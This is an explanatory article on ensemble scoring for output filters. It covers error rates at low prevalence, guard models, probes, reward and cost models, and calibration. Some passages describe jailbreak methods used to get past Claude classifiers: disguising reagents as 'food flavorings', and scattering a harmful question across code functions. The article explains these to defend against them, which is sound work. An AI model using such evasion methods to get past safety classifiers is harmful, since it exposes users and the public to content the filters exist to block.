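# Ensemble scoring for blocking policy-violating outputs of language models

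## What an output filter decides and how its errors are counted

An output filter scores each of a language model's outputs for how likely it is to break the developer's usage policy, then uses that score to decide whether to release the output to the user or block it. Companies that serve language models to the public run these filters on live traffic, and often base each decision on several scores, which together are called an ensemble. Filtering is difficult mostly because forbidden outputs are rare. If one output in ten thousand breaks the policy, a filter that wrongly flags one permitted output in a thousand will be wrong about most of what it blocks.

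An output is a violation if a written policy forbids it. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers its Claude models, lists prohibited uses and states that real-time safeguards may block or limit certain outputs. Any output the policy does not forbid is permitted, even if it looks alarming at first, such as help with a chemistry student's homework on toxic gases.

### From the prompt to the decision

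Suppose a user wants instructions for making a dangerous chemical and tells the model to call the reagents "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used this trick to get past an earlier Claude filter. One or more classifiers read the model's output, either as the model writes it or once it finishes, and each returns a number. The filter combines the numbers into a single score, such as 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares it with a threshold that the developer chose beforehand.

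An output that scores below the threshold goes to the user. If it scores at or above the threshold, the filter may block it or escalate the exchange to a slower and more accurate classifier or to a human reviewer. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system as a whole refused 0.05%. A gentler option is to have another model answer instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

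Developers also train the model to refuse, and that may be enough for ordinary harmful requests. But training alone does badly against people who are trying to get around it, which is why developers add a second layer. In 2025, Anthropic tried a set of advanced jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) on a Claude model with no filter, and 86% of them worked. With classifiers on inputs and outputs, the figure fell to 4.4%. The test was made up of attacks, so these numbers don't show how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, add that a separate check can still work after a new jailbreak has fooled the main model.

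Checking only the prompt takes less compute but can miss attacks that leave little in the prompt to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to piece it together. The prompt looked like code, and the harmful text appeared only in the answer. Checking only the output can also miss attacks, because a recipe made of "food flavorings" looks harmless without the prompt that set up the code words. So the team switched to a classifier that reads both. Paid attackers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system, and they found 2 in 226,000 on the new one. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

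Filters use several scores to save compute and catch more violations. A probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model generating the text, takes almost no compute to run. A guard model, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, takes far more. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a guard model together stopped more attacks than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

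### Counting the errors

Each decision has one of four outcomes: the filter flags a violation, misses a violation, flags a permitted output or releases a permitted output. Recall is the share of violations that the filter flags, and one minus recall is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted outputs that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations. It depends on recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence, which is the share of all outputs that are violations.

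At a prevalence of 0.01%, 1,000,000 exchanges contain 100 violations. A filter with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 permitted outputs. Precision is therefore about 8%, meaning that eleven of every twelve blocked outputs did not violate policy. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% at the same recall reduces the false flags to about 100 and raises precision to 47%.

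| False-positive rate | False flags per million exchanges | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,000 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

The table holds recall at 90% in every row, which makes the lower rows look better than they should. With a higher threshold, the filter usually raises fewer false flags but also misses more violations. If recall dropped to 60% at the 0.01% rate, precision would be 38%, and the filter would miss 40 violations instead of 10.

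The precision of the filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate rises above 99% on a test set where 43.7% of the items are harmful, though the filter itself hasn't changed. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, reports that share for a Polish test set and contrasts it with real user traffic, where only a few percent of inputs were harmful. On the real traffic, one general-purpose guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, had a precision of 11.4%, and the narrower Bielik Guard reached 77.7%. The general-purpose model covers more kinds of harm, so some of its "false" flags may be correct under its own rules. Even so, a ranking from one kind of data doesn't carry over to the other, and a developer who picks a guard model by its benchmark precision may get very different precision in use.

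Off-the-shelf guard models have false-positive rates far above 0.1%. *Exstill* (2026) reports that its own guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content across 21 public benchmarks, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 16–17% for multilingual guards on Polish prompts. Rates on live traffic may be lower, because benchmarks tend to contain more tricky harmless items, but they would have to be about a hundred times lower to reach 0.1%.

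The 0.1% target comes from practice. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and they regarded an earlier system's 0.38% refusal rate as a serious obstacle to deployment. Users notice false positives quickly. After complaints about Fable 5's safeguards, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

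Published rates don't all have the same denominator. The 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the share of all queries that the system refused, including correct refusals, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as a rate on harmless queries. Violations are so rare that the two rates can hardly differ by much. Even if every refusal had been a mistake, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%. Anthropic also said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a session can include many exchanges, so this figure isn't directly comparable with a per-query rate. If its errors were independent, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per exchange would wrongly flag at least one exchange in about 5% of 50-exchange sessions.

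A test that finds no false positives can also mislead. Anthropic reported none for a classifier of nuclear-weapons queries in a preliminary test on hundreds of synthetic cases. When a test on *n* permitted cases produces no false flags, the true false-positive rate may still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 1% for 300 cases. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 permitted cases with no false flags.

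### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold increases both recall and false positives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis at each threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted output. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every violation scores higher than every permitted output.

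AUC is nearly useless for a filter that has to run at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. That range covers a thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis, so it can add at most 0.001 to the area. The rest of the area comes from thresholds that the developer will never use. For example, a filter A that catches no violations at false-positive rates below 1%, and all of them at 1% and above, has an AUC of 0.99. Filter B catches 90% of violations at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its catch rate then rises in a straight line to 100% at a false-positive rate of 100%, which gives an AUC of about 0.95. A has the higher AUC but would catch no violations at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

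Something similar happens with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which many guard-model papers report. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guards by F1 and then by recall, with each guard's threshold set to flag no more than 5% of safe items. The DeepSeek and GLM models came closest to the paper's own guard on F1, but neither came second at the 5% limit, where the paper's guard caught 93.2% of harmful responses and the runner-up caught 65.7%. The paper attributes this to the rival models' scores bunching up near 0 and 1. A violation and a harmless but suspicious output then get almost the same score, so a threshold high enough to release the harmless output also releases the violation. The 5% limit is fifty times the 0.1% rate acceptable for a blocking filter, so this comparison doesn't show which guard would do best at that lower rate.

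### Probability, odds and logits

Probabilities are awkward to work with near 0 and 1, where small differences can matter a lot. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999, for example, cuts the chance of being wrong by a factor of ten. This change is easier to see in the odds, p/(1−p), which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and most classifiers produce their scores on this scale.

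| Probability of violation | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

On the logit scale, evidence combines by addition. In the example of a million exchanges, the odds of a violation before the filter runs are 1 to 9,999, a logit of −9.21. A flag multiplies the odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, 0.9/0.001 = 900, which adds 6.80 to the logit. The sum is −2.41, a probability of about 8%, which matches the precision found earlier and is low despite the strong evidence from the flag because violations are so rare.

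A score is calibrated if, among outputs it gives a probability p of violating the policy, a fraction p do violate it. For example, of 1,000 outputs that a calibrated filter scores at 0.9, about 900 violate the policy.

### When reviewers disagree about what a violation is

All these rates assume that someone knows which outputs are violations. In practice a reviewer judges each output against the policy, and another reviewer may judge differently. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and 27.5% of the prompts switched between safe and harmful. When the annotators disagreed with each other, they mostly differed by one step on a four-point scale, so labels are fairly reliable for clear cases and less reliable near the boundary. Language models acting as annotators also disagree. In *Understanding Annotator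 Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of them disagreed on 10–20% of the items in another dataset, BeaverTails.

Developers who review their guard's apparent errors tend to conclude that the benchmark was wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes 77% of its guard's apparent misses to harmless items labeled "harmful". *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its guard's false positives were items that arguably deserved a flag. Benchmarks can err in both directions, but each team was reviewing its own model's errors, and each correction made that model look better.

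When the rates being measured are very low, even a few wrong labels can distort them badly. Suppose that 0.5% of the items labelled "permitted" in a test set are really violations. A perfect filter would flag them all, and its measured false-positive rate would be 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit. Wrong labels distort recall even more on live traffic. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of permitted outputs as violations, they add about 1,000 false violations to the 100 real ones in the million exchanges, and a perfect filter appears to have a recall of 9%.

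Some developers use a stronger classifier in place of human reviewers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations. They report that it flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for violations that both missed.

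False positives are easier to recheck than missed violations, since people can reread everything the filter flagged. Missed violations are among the outputs it released (nearly a million in the example), and hardly anyone reads those. *Bielik Guard* could not report recall on real traffic because annotators had labelled only the texts that at least one classifier had flagged.

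## Where the scores come from: guard models, probes and reward models

The score that a filter compares with its threshold usually comes from a guard model, a probe or a reward model, and its meaning depends on the source. A guard model's score is meant as a probability. A raw reward isn't one, and the same value can belong to a good answer on one prompt and a dangerous answer on another. Some developers add a trust score, which estimates how reliable an answer or a verdict is.

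### Guard models

A guard model reads a conversation, along with instructions for judging it, and writes a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". A bare verdict gives the developer no threshold to move, so filters use the probability behind it. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Call the raw score of "unsafe" *u* and that of "safe" *s*. The filter ignores every other token and renormalizes over these two:

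p(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*u*) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(*u* − *s*))), so *u* − *s* is the logit of a violation. If *u* is 12.0 and *s* is 9.8, the logit is 2.2 and the probability is 0.90. The logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)), turns a logit *t* back into a probability.

The label words vary. Liu and colleagues list "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no" as alternatives. A filter that looks up the wrong pair will still get a number between 0 and 1, so renormalizing can hide the mistake. If a guard gives 2% to "unsafe", 1% to "safe" and 97% to other tokens, the formula returns 0.67, even though the guard had only a 3% chance of producing either label. It's worth logging the labels' total probability before renormalization.

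A guard model needs only text, so it can check the outputs of any model, including one that the developer reaches through another company's interface. However, the developer has to run a second language model on the whole conversation. This takes a single pass if the guard gives its verdict first. Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, which takes more compute. The reasoning usually implies the verdict before the guard generates the label token, so the label probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, and moving the threshold changes few decisions. The next section discusses how accurate these probabilities are.

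Most open guards have a fixed policy. Their developers choose a list of forbidden categories, label examples accordingly and train on the labels. For example, Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard from Alibaba with 1.19 million training examples and eight categories of forbidden output, from violence to copyright violation. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others forbid. To find such content, the team split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team labelled examples "controversial" if the pair disagreed on them.

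With three labels, the denominator of the formula has three terms. A strict filter adds the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial", while a loose one uses "unsafe" alone. Which mode works better depends on the benchmark. On prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, the 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it had 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. The Qwen Team reports an average of 89.3 over seven prompt benchmarks, but that average uses the better mode for each benchmark, which a developer can't identify without labeled data. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard model. For responses, the choice of mode hardly matters, and strict mode alone averages 83.6, far above the 67.5 of Meta's Llama Guard 4.

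### Guards that take the policy as text

A guard with a fixed policy applies the categories it learned in training. Its instructions may spell them out, as Qwen3Guard's do, but a developer who wants different rules usually has to label new data and retrain. Several recent guards can instead apply rules that the developer writes into their input. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, includes both kinds among its baselines.

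| Guard | Parameters | Policy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 2025) | 12 billion | Fixed | Safe or unsafe |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Fixed | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | 21 or 117 billion | Supplied as text | Reasoning, then a verdict |
| DynaGuard (2025) | 4 or 8 billion | Supplied as text | Pass or fail |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 (IBM, 2026) | 8 billion | Criteria supplied as text | Verdict |
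| AdaGuard (2026) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Supplied as text | Explanation, then the rules broken |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model activates 5.1 billion parameters per token and fits on a single H100 data-center GPU, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. Developers can write their own policies for it or start from published ones, such as those in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

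Guards that reason from the policy text are flexible, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat them. Safety reasoning also took as much as 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches, even though smaller classifiers choose which content it is applied to. Accuracy is modest too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave the guard several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the guard was right under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of items right, against 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for a guard that OpenAI keeps in house. Accuracy on any single policy must therefore be higher.

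Pasting a new policy into the prompt of a fixed-policy guard barely works. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which caught 26% of violations on their own test set and 2% on DynaBench, a test set from the makers of DynaGuard. The DynaBench result is weaker evidence because that test set includes rules such as "Never use emojis", which no safety taxonomy covers.

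Guard models built for the job do better, but each does best on its own makers' test. On AdaGuard's test set, AdaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model was right on 89.5% of cases and DynaGuard's on 64.1%. On DynaBench, DynaGuard's own test, DynaGuard scored 80.1% and AdaGuard 76.8%. Neither is accurate enough to block outputs by itself. The precision and recall that Feng and colleagues report imply that AdaGuard flagged about 3% of permitted cases on its own test set and 21% on DynaBench.

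Longer policies with exceptions are harder still. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a conversation and a policy could identify the exact set of rules that the conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules, GPT-5.5 got the set exactly right 54% of the time and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 39%. Adding exceptions and conditional rules brought the average policy to 29 rules, and the rates fell to 35% and 2%. A common error was to react to a keyword and overlook who was speaking. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a claim when the chatbot had quoted or denied it.

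Much of the guard's trouble came from handling the whole policy at once. When Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time, along with the other rules that affected that rule, gpt-oss-safeguard's exact-match rate on the policies with exceptions rose from 2% to 42%. A developer with a long policy should probably do the same, although a policy with 29 rules would then need 29 calls per output. A blocking filter's task is easier than the benchmark's, because the filter only has to detect whether any rule was broken. But the conversations broke five to seven rules each on average, so the results are weak evidence of how often a guard would flag a conversation that broke none.

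When a guard returns a list of rules, the filter still needs a single number. AdaGuard writes a reserved marker when no rule applies, so one minus the probability of that marker can serve as the violation score.

### Scoring the text instead of the verdict

A verdict token puts the whole judgment in one place, and small changes in wording can tip it. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, show that moving the phrase "credit card details" to another part of a request can reverse the verdicts of ordinary guards. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, works the other way round. It uses a language model that fills in hidden words from the visible ones around them. The guard hides parts of the response, puts the label "unsafe" in view and measures how well the model predicts the hidden words. It then repeats this with "safe" in view. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

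score = log p(response | prompt, unsafe) − log p(response | prompt, safe)

By Bayes' rule, the score is the logit of "unsafe" if safe and unsafe responses are equally common, so σ(score) is the probability that the response is unsafe under that assumption. Every word of the response contributes to the score. On held-out benchmarks, the guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3Guard. The method takes more compute than reading one verdict because the model must fill in several samples of hidden words under each label.

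### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and puts the sum through the logistic function:

p(violation) = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*)

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations at one layer, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights and *b* is a constant. The developer runs the model on labelled examples, saves the activations and fits the weights and the constant by logistic regression. The model doesn't change. A probe on Google's small 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has 2,304 weights.

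A probe reads the model's activations, which exist only inside the computer that runs the model. A company that rents a model through an API gets back text, sometimes with token probabilities, so it can't attach a probe. A probe's weights are also specific to one model. Activation number 500 means something different in another model, and its meaning may change when the developer retrains the same one, so a new version needs at least a fresh test and probably a new probe.

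A probe adds little computation because the language model has already produced the activations it uses. The activations at each token depend on all the text before it, so a probe on the last token of an answer can draw on the prompt as well. In the "food flavorings" attack, the model has processed both the code words and their definitions by then. The developer has to test whether a weighted sum of the activations can detect the attack.

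Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran such a test at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. The simplest probe reduced a long prompt to one score by averaging the activations over all tokens. This dilutes a short dangerous passage, because ten tokens in a thousand make up 1% of the average. Another probe scored each token and kept a running average in which the newest token counted for half, then took the highest value the average reached. Ten dangerous tokens in a row, each scored at 1, bring that average above 0.99 however long the prompt is.

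| Classifier | Added compute, as a share of the main model's | Detection of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | about 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Probe with a running average | about 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the running average |
| Copy of the main model's last layer, retrained | about 4% | Slightly better than a separate classifier costing 25% |

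The compute figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that need the least compute are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't publish its models' architecture. The ranking is still informative because Cunningham and colleagues measured detection at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range a filter might use. But they scored only prompts, on one subject, and the attackers who wrote those prompts had not been trying to fool a probe. The result supports using probes for a first score that takes little compute more than using them as the only defense. Scoring an answer while the model is still writing it raises further training problems, which a later section covers.

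### Reward models and the missing zero

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers to the same prompt people will pick as the better one. This training causes problems when developers use the model as a safety score by blocking whatever gets a low reward. They may be tempted to do so because developers who fine-tune a language model often have a reward model already.

The usual formula, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each answer a positive strength. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

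p(A beats B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

Writing each strength as exp(*r*), where *r* is the reward, and dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*(A)) gives

p(A beats B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding a constant *c* to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves this difference unchanged, because (*r*(A) + *c*) − (*r*(B) + *c*) = *r*(A) − *r*(B). The constant can be different for every prompt, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. Two reward models that differ only by such constants predict every human choice equally well, so the training data provides no basis for choosing between them.

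The made-up rewards below show how this affects a threshold. The second model gives every answer to the bomb question a reward 2 lower than the first model does, and every answer to the tax question a reward 4 higher.

| Answer | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb question: refusal | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Bomb question: instructions | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Tax question: good answer | −1.5 | 2.5 |
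| Tax question: poor answer | −4.5 | −0.5 |

Both models predict that people will choose the better answer to each question 95% of the time. But a filter that blocks outputs with rewards below −3 would block only the poor tax answer if it used the first model, and only the bomb instructions if it used the second. In real reward models, one network scores all prompts, so similar prompts tend to get similar constants. Rewards may therefore be roughly comparable across prompts, but training doesn't ensure this, so a developer who relies on it needs to check it on labelled outputs.

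In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) scored a small model's answers with a public reward model, whose outputs ran from about −10 to +3, and counted answers below −3 as harmful. Pant chose this cut-off after looking through samples in which harmful answers scored below −4 and harmless ones between −2 and +1. That is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't measure the cut-off's false-positive rate or recall. The test had 50 prompts, all containing "kill", "murder" or "rape", and the four versions of the model gave between 18 and 24 harmless answers. These differences are so small that moving the cut-off by half a point could change the ranking.

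A low reward may also have nothing to do with harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) includes an example prompt that asks how to become a serial killer. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here, because a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless. A reward model trained on general preferences combines both judgments into one number, so a rude but harmless reply can score below a polite and dangerous one. A later section describes the further distortions that arise from training a language model to maximize a reward.

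### Cost models

*Safe RLHF* used two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and gave the cost model a meaningful zero. The annotators did two things. They labelled each answer harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they picked the more harmful answer in each pair. If A is the more harmful answer, *C* is the cost, and *s* is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless, the training loss for the pair is

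−log σ(*C*(A) − *C*(B)) − log σ(*s*(A)·*C*(A)) − log σ(*s*(B)·*C*(B))

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which stays the same when a constant is added to both costs, but the other two terms change. For example, a harmless answer with a cost of −2 has a label term of −log σ(2), or 0.13. Adding 5 to every cost raises that answer's cost to 3 and its label term to −log σ(−3), or 3.05. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, on every prompt. Dai and colleagues describe this as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border between harmful and harmless and has a cost of zero.

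Later researchers adopted the convention. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains its own cost model and counts answers scoring above zero as harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparison term forces the cost model to rate one of two harmless answers as worse, and gives an example in which the cost model scored a safe answer at 0.80, on the unsafe side. The paper replaces the cost model with a plain harmful-or-harmless classifier, which scored the same answer at 0.05.

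The objection is only partly right. The comparison term rewards a gap between the two costs, and costs of −6 and −3 have one even though both are well below zero. But the term keeps pushing costs apart for reasons unrelated to the harm labels, so σ(*C*) need not match the share of harmful answers at that cost. If the filter only has to detect violations, the plain classifier is simpler. The comparisons are useful when the filter should also treat severe violations differently from mild ones.

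Severity labels can serve the same purpose. In *Safe RLHF-V*, a follow-up for models that handle images, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators grade harm as minor, moderate or severe. A guard trained on these grades flagged 20% of harmless items, compared with 47% for one trained on two labels. Recall also fell, from 93% to 87%.

### Turning a reward into a probability

A developer with a reward model and a few hundred labelled outputs doesn't need to train a cost model. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for another kind of classifier, fits a logistic regression with the reward as its only input:

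p(violation) = σ(*a*·*r* + *b*)

Fitting sets *a* and *b* to the values that make the labels most probable. *a* is normally negative, because a higher reward should mean a lower chance of violation. If *a* = −1.5 and *b* = −4.5, for example, a reward of −3 means a 0.50 probability of violation, −4 means 0.82 and −2 means 0.18. If Pant's cut-off had come from a fit like this, a reader could tell how many harmless answers near it would be caught.

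The probabilities hold only for traffic with the same share of violations as the labelled sample. If half the sample were violations and the live prevalence were 0.01%, the developer would have to add −9.21, the logit of 0.01%, to every logit. The output at 0.82 has a logit of 1.5, which would become −7.71, a probability of about 0.04%.

Platt scaling doesn't fix the missing zero either. It applies the same *a* and *b* to every prompt, so it only reverses the order of the outputs. If the bomb instructions had a higher reward than the poor tax answer, they will have a lower violation probability. One remedy is to score a standard refusal to the same prompt and subtract its reward from the output's reward. This cancels the prompt's constant, and the developer then fits *a* and *b* to the difference. The method takes a second pass through the reward model, and it makes sense only if that model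 was trained on harmlessness. A model trained on helpfulness will score a helpful answer above a refusal whether or not the answer breaks the policy.

### Trust scores

In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), Heinrich Jiang and colleagues proposed a score for the reliability of a classifier's verdict. The method drops the outliers from each class of labelled examples, then measures the distance from a new item to the nearest remaining example of the class the classifier chose, and to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The trust score is the second distance divided by the first.

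Suppose a guard calls an output safe. If the nearest safe example is at distance 2 and the nearest violation is at distance 6, the trust score is 6/2 = 3, which supports the verdict. If the distances are 4 and 2, the score is 2/4 = 0.5, which casts doubt on the verdict. The method needs only the verdict from the classifier. But the ratio isn't a probability, and its reliability depends on the measure of distance, which for text is usually the distance between numerical summaries made by another model.

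Most confidence scores today come from language models that are either trained on examples of right and wrong answers or prompted to give a score. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared eight such scores on 10,705 answers from Gemma 2. Nearly all the questions asked for a fact from a given passage, and the model got 81% of them right. The task was to act automatically on the answers most likely to be correct and send the rest to a person. The table shows six of the scores. Its calibration column gives the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Its last column gives the number of answers the system could accept while keeping the accepted answers 95% accurate.

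| Score | AUC | ECE | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |
| Separate classifier that reads only the text | 0.80 | 0.30 | 22.7% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Model built to return probabilities for typed questions | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| The same model, prompted to judge the answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
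| The same model, stating its confidence as it answers | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% |

The scores with the smallest calibration errors were nearly useless for this task. A score that always returns 0.81 would be perfectly calibrated here but would not separate right answers from wrong ones, and the two prompted scores were close to that. The stated confidence took only 8 distinct values across all the answers and the judge's score took 13, which left few places to put a threshold. The probe separated right from wrong answers well, but its scores were too low. Platt scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so it cannot help a score that ranks badly.

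The probe's lead shrank in absolute terms on six sets of questions it was not trained on. Even with a new threshold chosen on those sets, it could accept only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, though no other score could accept more than 0.4%. All the results come from one small model, which also served as the judge. A larger judge might do much better, so the study is stronger evidence for probes than against judges in general.

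A confidence score measures whether an output is correct, not whether it is permitted, so a filter that blocked outputs with low scores would pass an accurate recipe for a nerve agent and block a wrong date for a battle. Alves and Vermeersch suggest that training the same probe on safety labels would make it produce a risk score. They did not try this, but it is plausible because the result would be the kind of probe that Anthropic tested.

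A trust score can still be useful if it estimates whether the guard's verdict is right instead of whether the answer is accurate. For example, it could help decide which outputs go to a slower classifier. It should add information that the guard's own probability lacks, and the distance to known violations might do this. If the guard is calibrated, its probability *p* that an output is a violation already gives the chance that the verdict is right, which is *p* for "unsafe" and 1 − *p* for "safe". Trust in the verdict also doesn't reflect that missing a violation and flagging a safe output are unequal errors. A "safe" verdict on an output with a violation probability of 0.1 is 90% likely to be right, so a filter that escalates only verdicts below 80% trust would release it. If 0.01% of outputs are violations, that output is a thousand times as likely to be a violation as the average one.

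## Checking and correcting the probabilities

A guard model's score of 0.95 rarely means that 95% of outputs with that score are violations. To check the scores, a developer labels a sample of outputs, groups them by score and compares the share of violations in each group with the scores. If they differ, a simple formula can usually bring the scores closer to the measured shares. The developer then has to test the corrected scores on outputs from another source, because a correction that works well on the data used to fit it may do little elsewhere.

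### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

The table shows made-up results for 1,000 labelled outputs, half of them violations.

| Average score in the bin | Outputs | Violations | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of violations against the average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the top point falls below the diagonal and the bottom point lies above it, so the scores are too extreme at both ends. This is the usual pattern of overconfidence.

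The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. If a bin has *n* of the *N* outputs, an average score *p* and a share of violations *v*, then

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) · |*v* − *p*|

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04.

Many papers, including one by Liu and colleagues, instead bin outputs by the guard's confidence in its verdict, whether that verdict is "safe" or "unsafe", and compare confidence with accuracy. This can hide errors that matter for a filter. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts, each with 95% confidence. If all 90 of its "safe" verdicts are right but only 5 of its 10 "unsafe" verdicts are, its accuracy is 95% and its calibration looks perfect, even though half of its flags are wrong. A developer building a filter should therefore bin outputs by the probability of violation.

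Small samples inflate the ECE, because chance alone moves each bin's observed frequency away from its predicted probability, and the formula counts every deviation as an error. With 60 outputs spread evenly over eight bins between 0.5 and 1, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an ECE of around 12%.

### The Brier score

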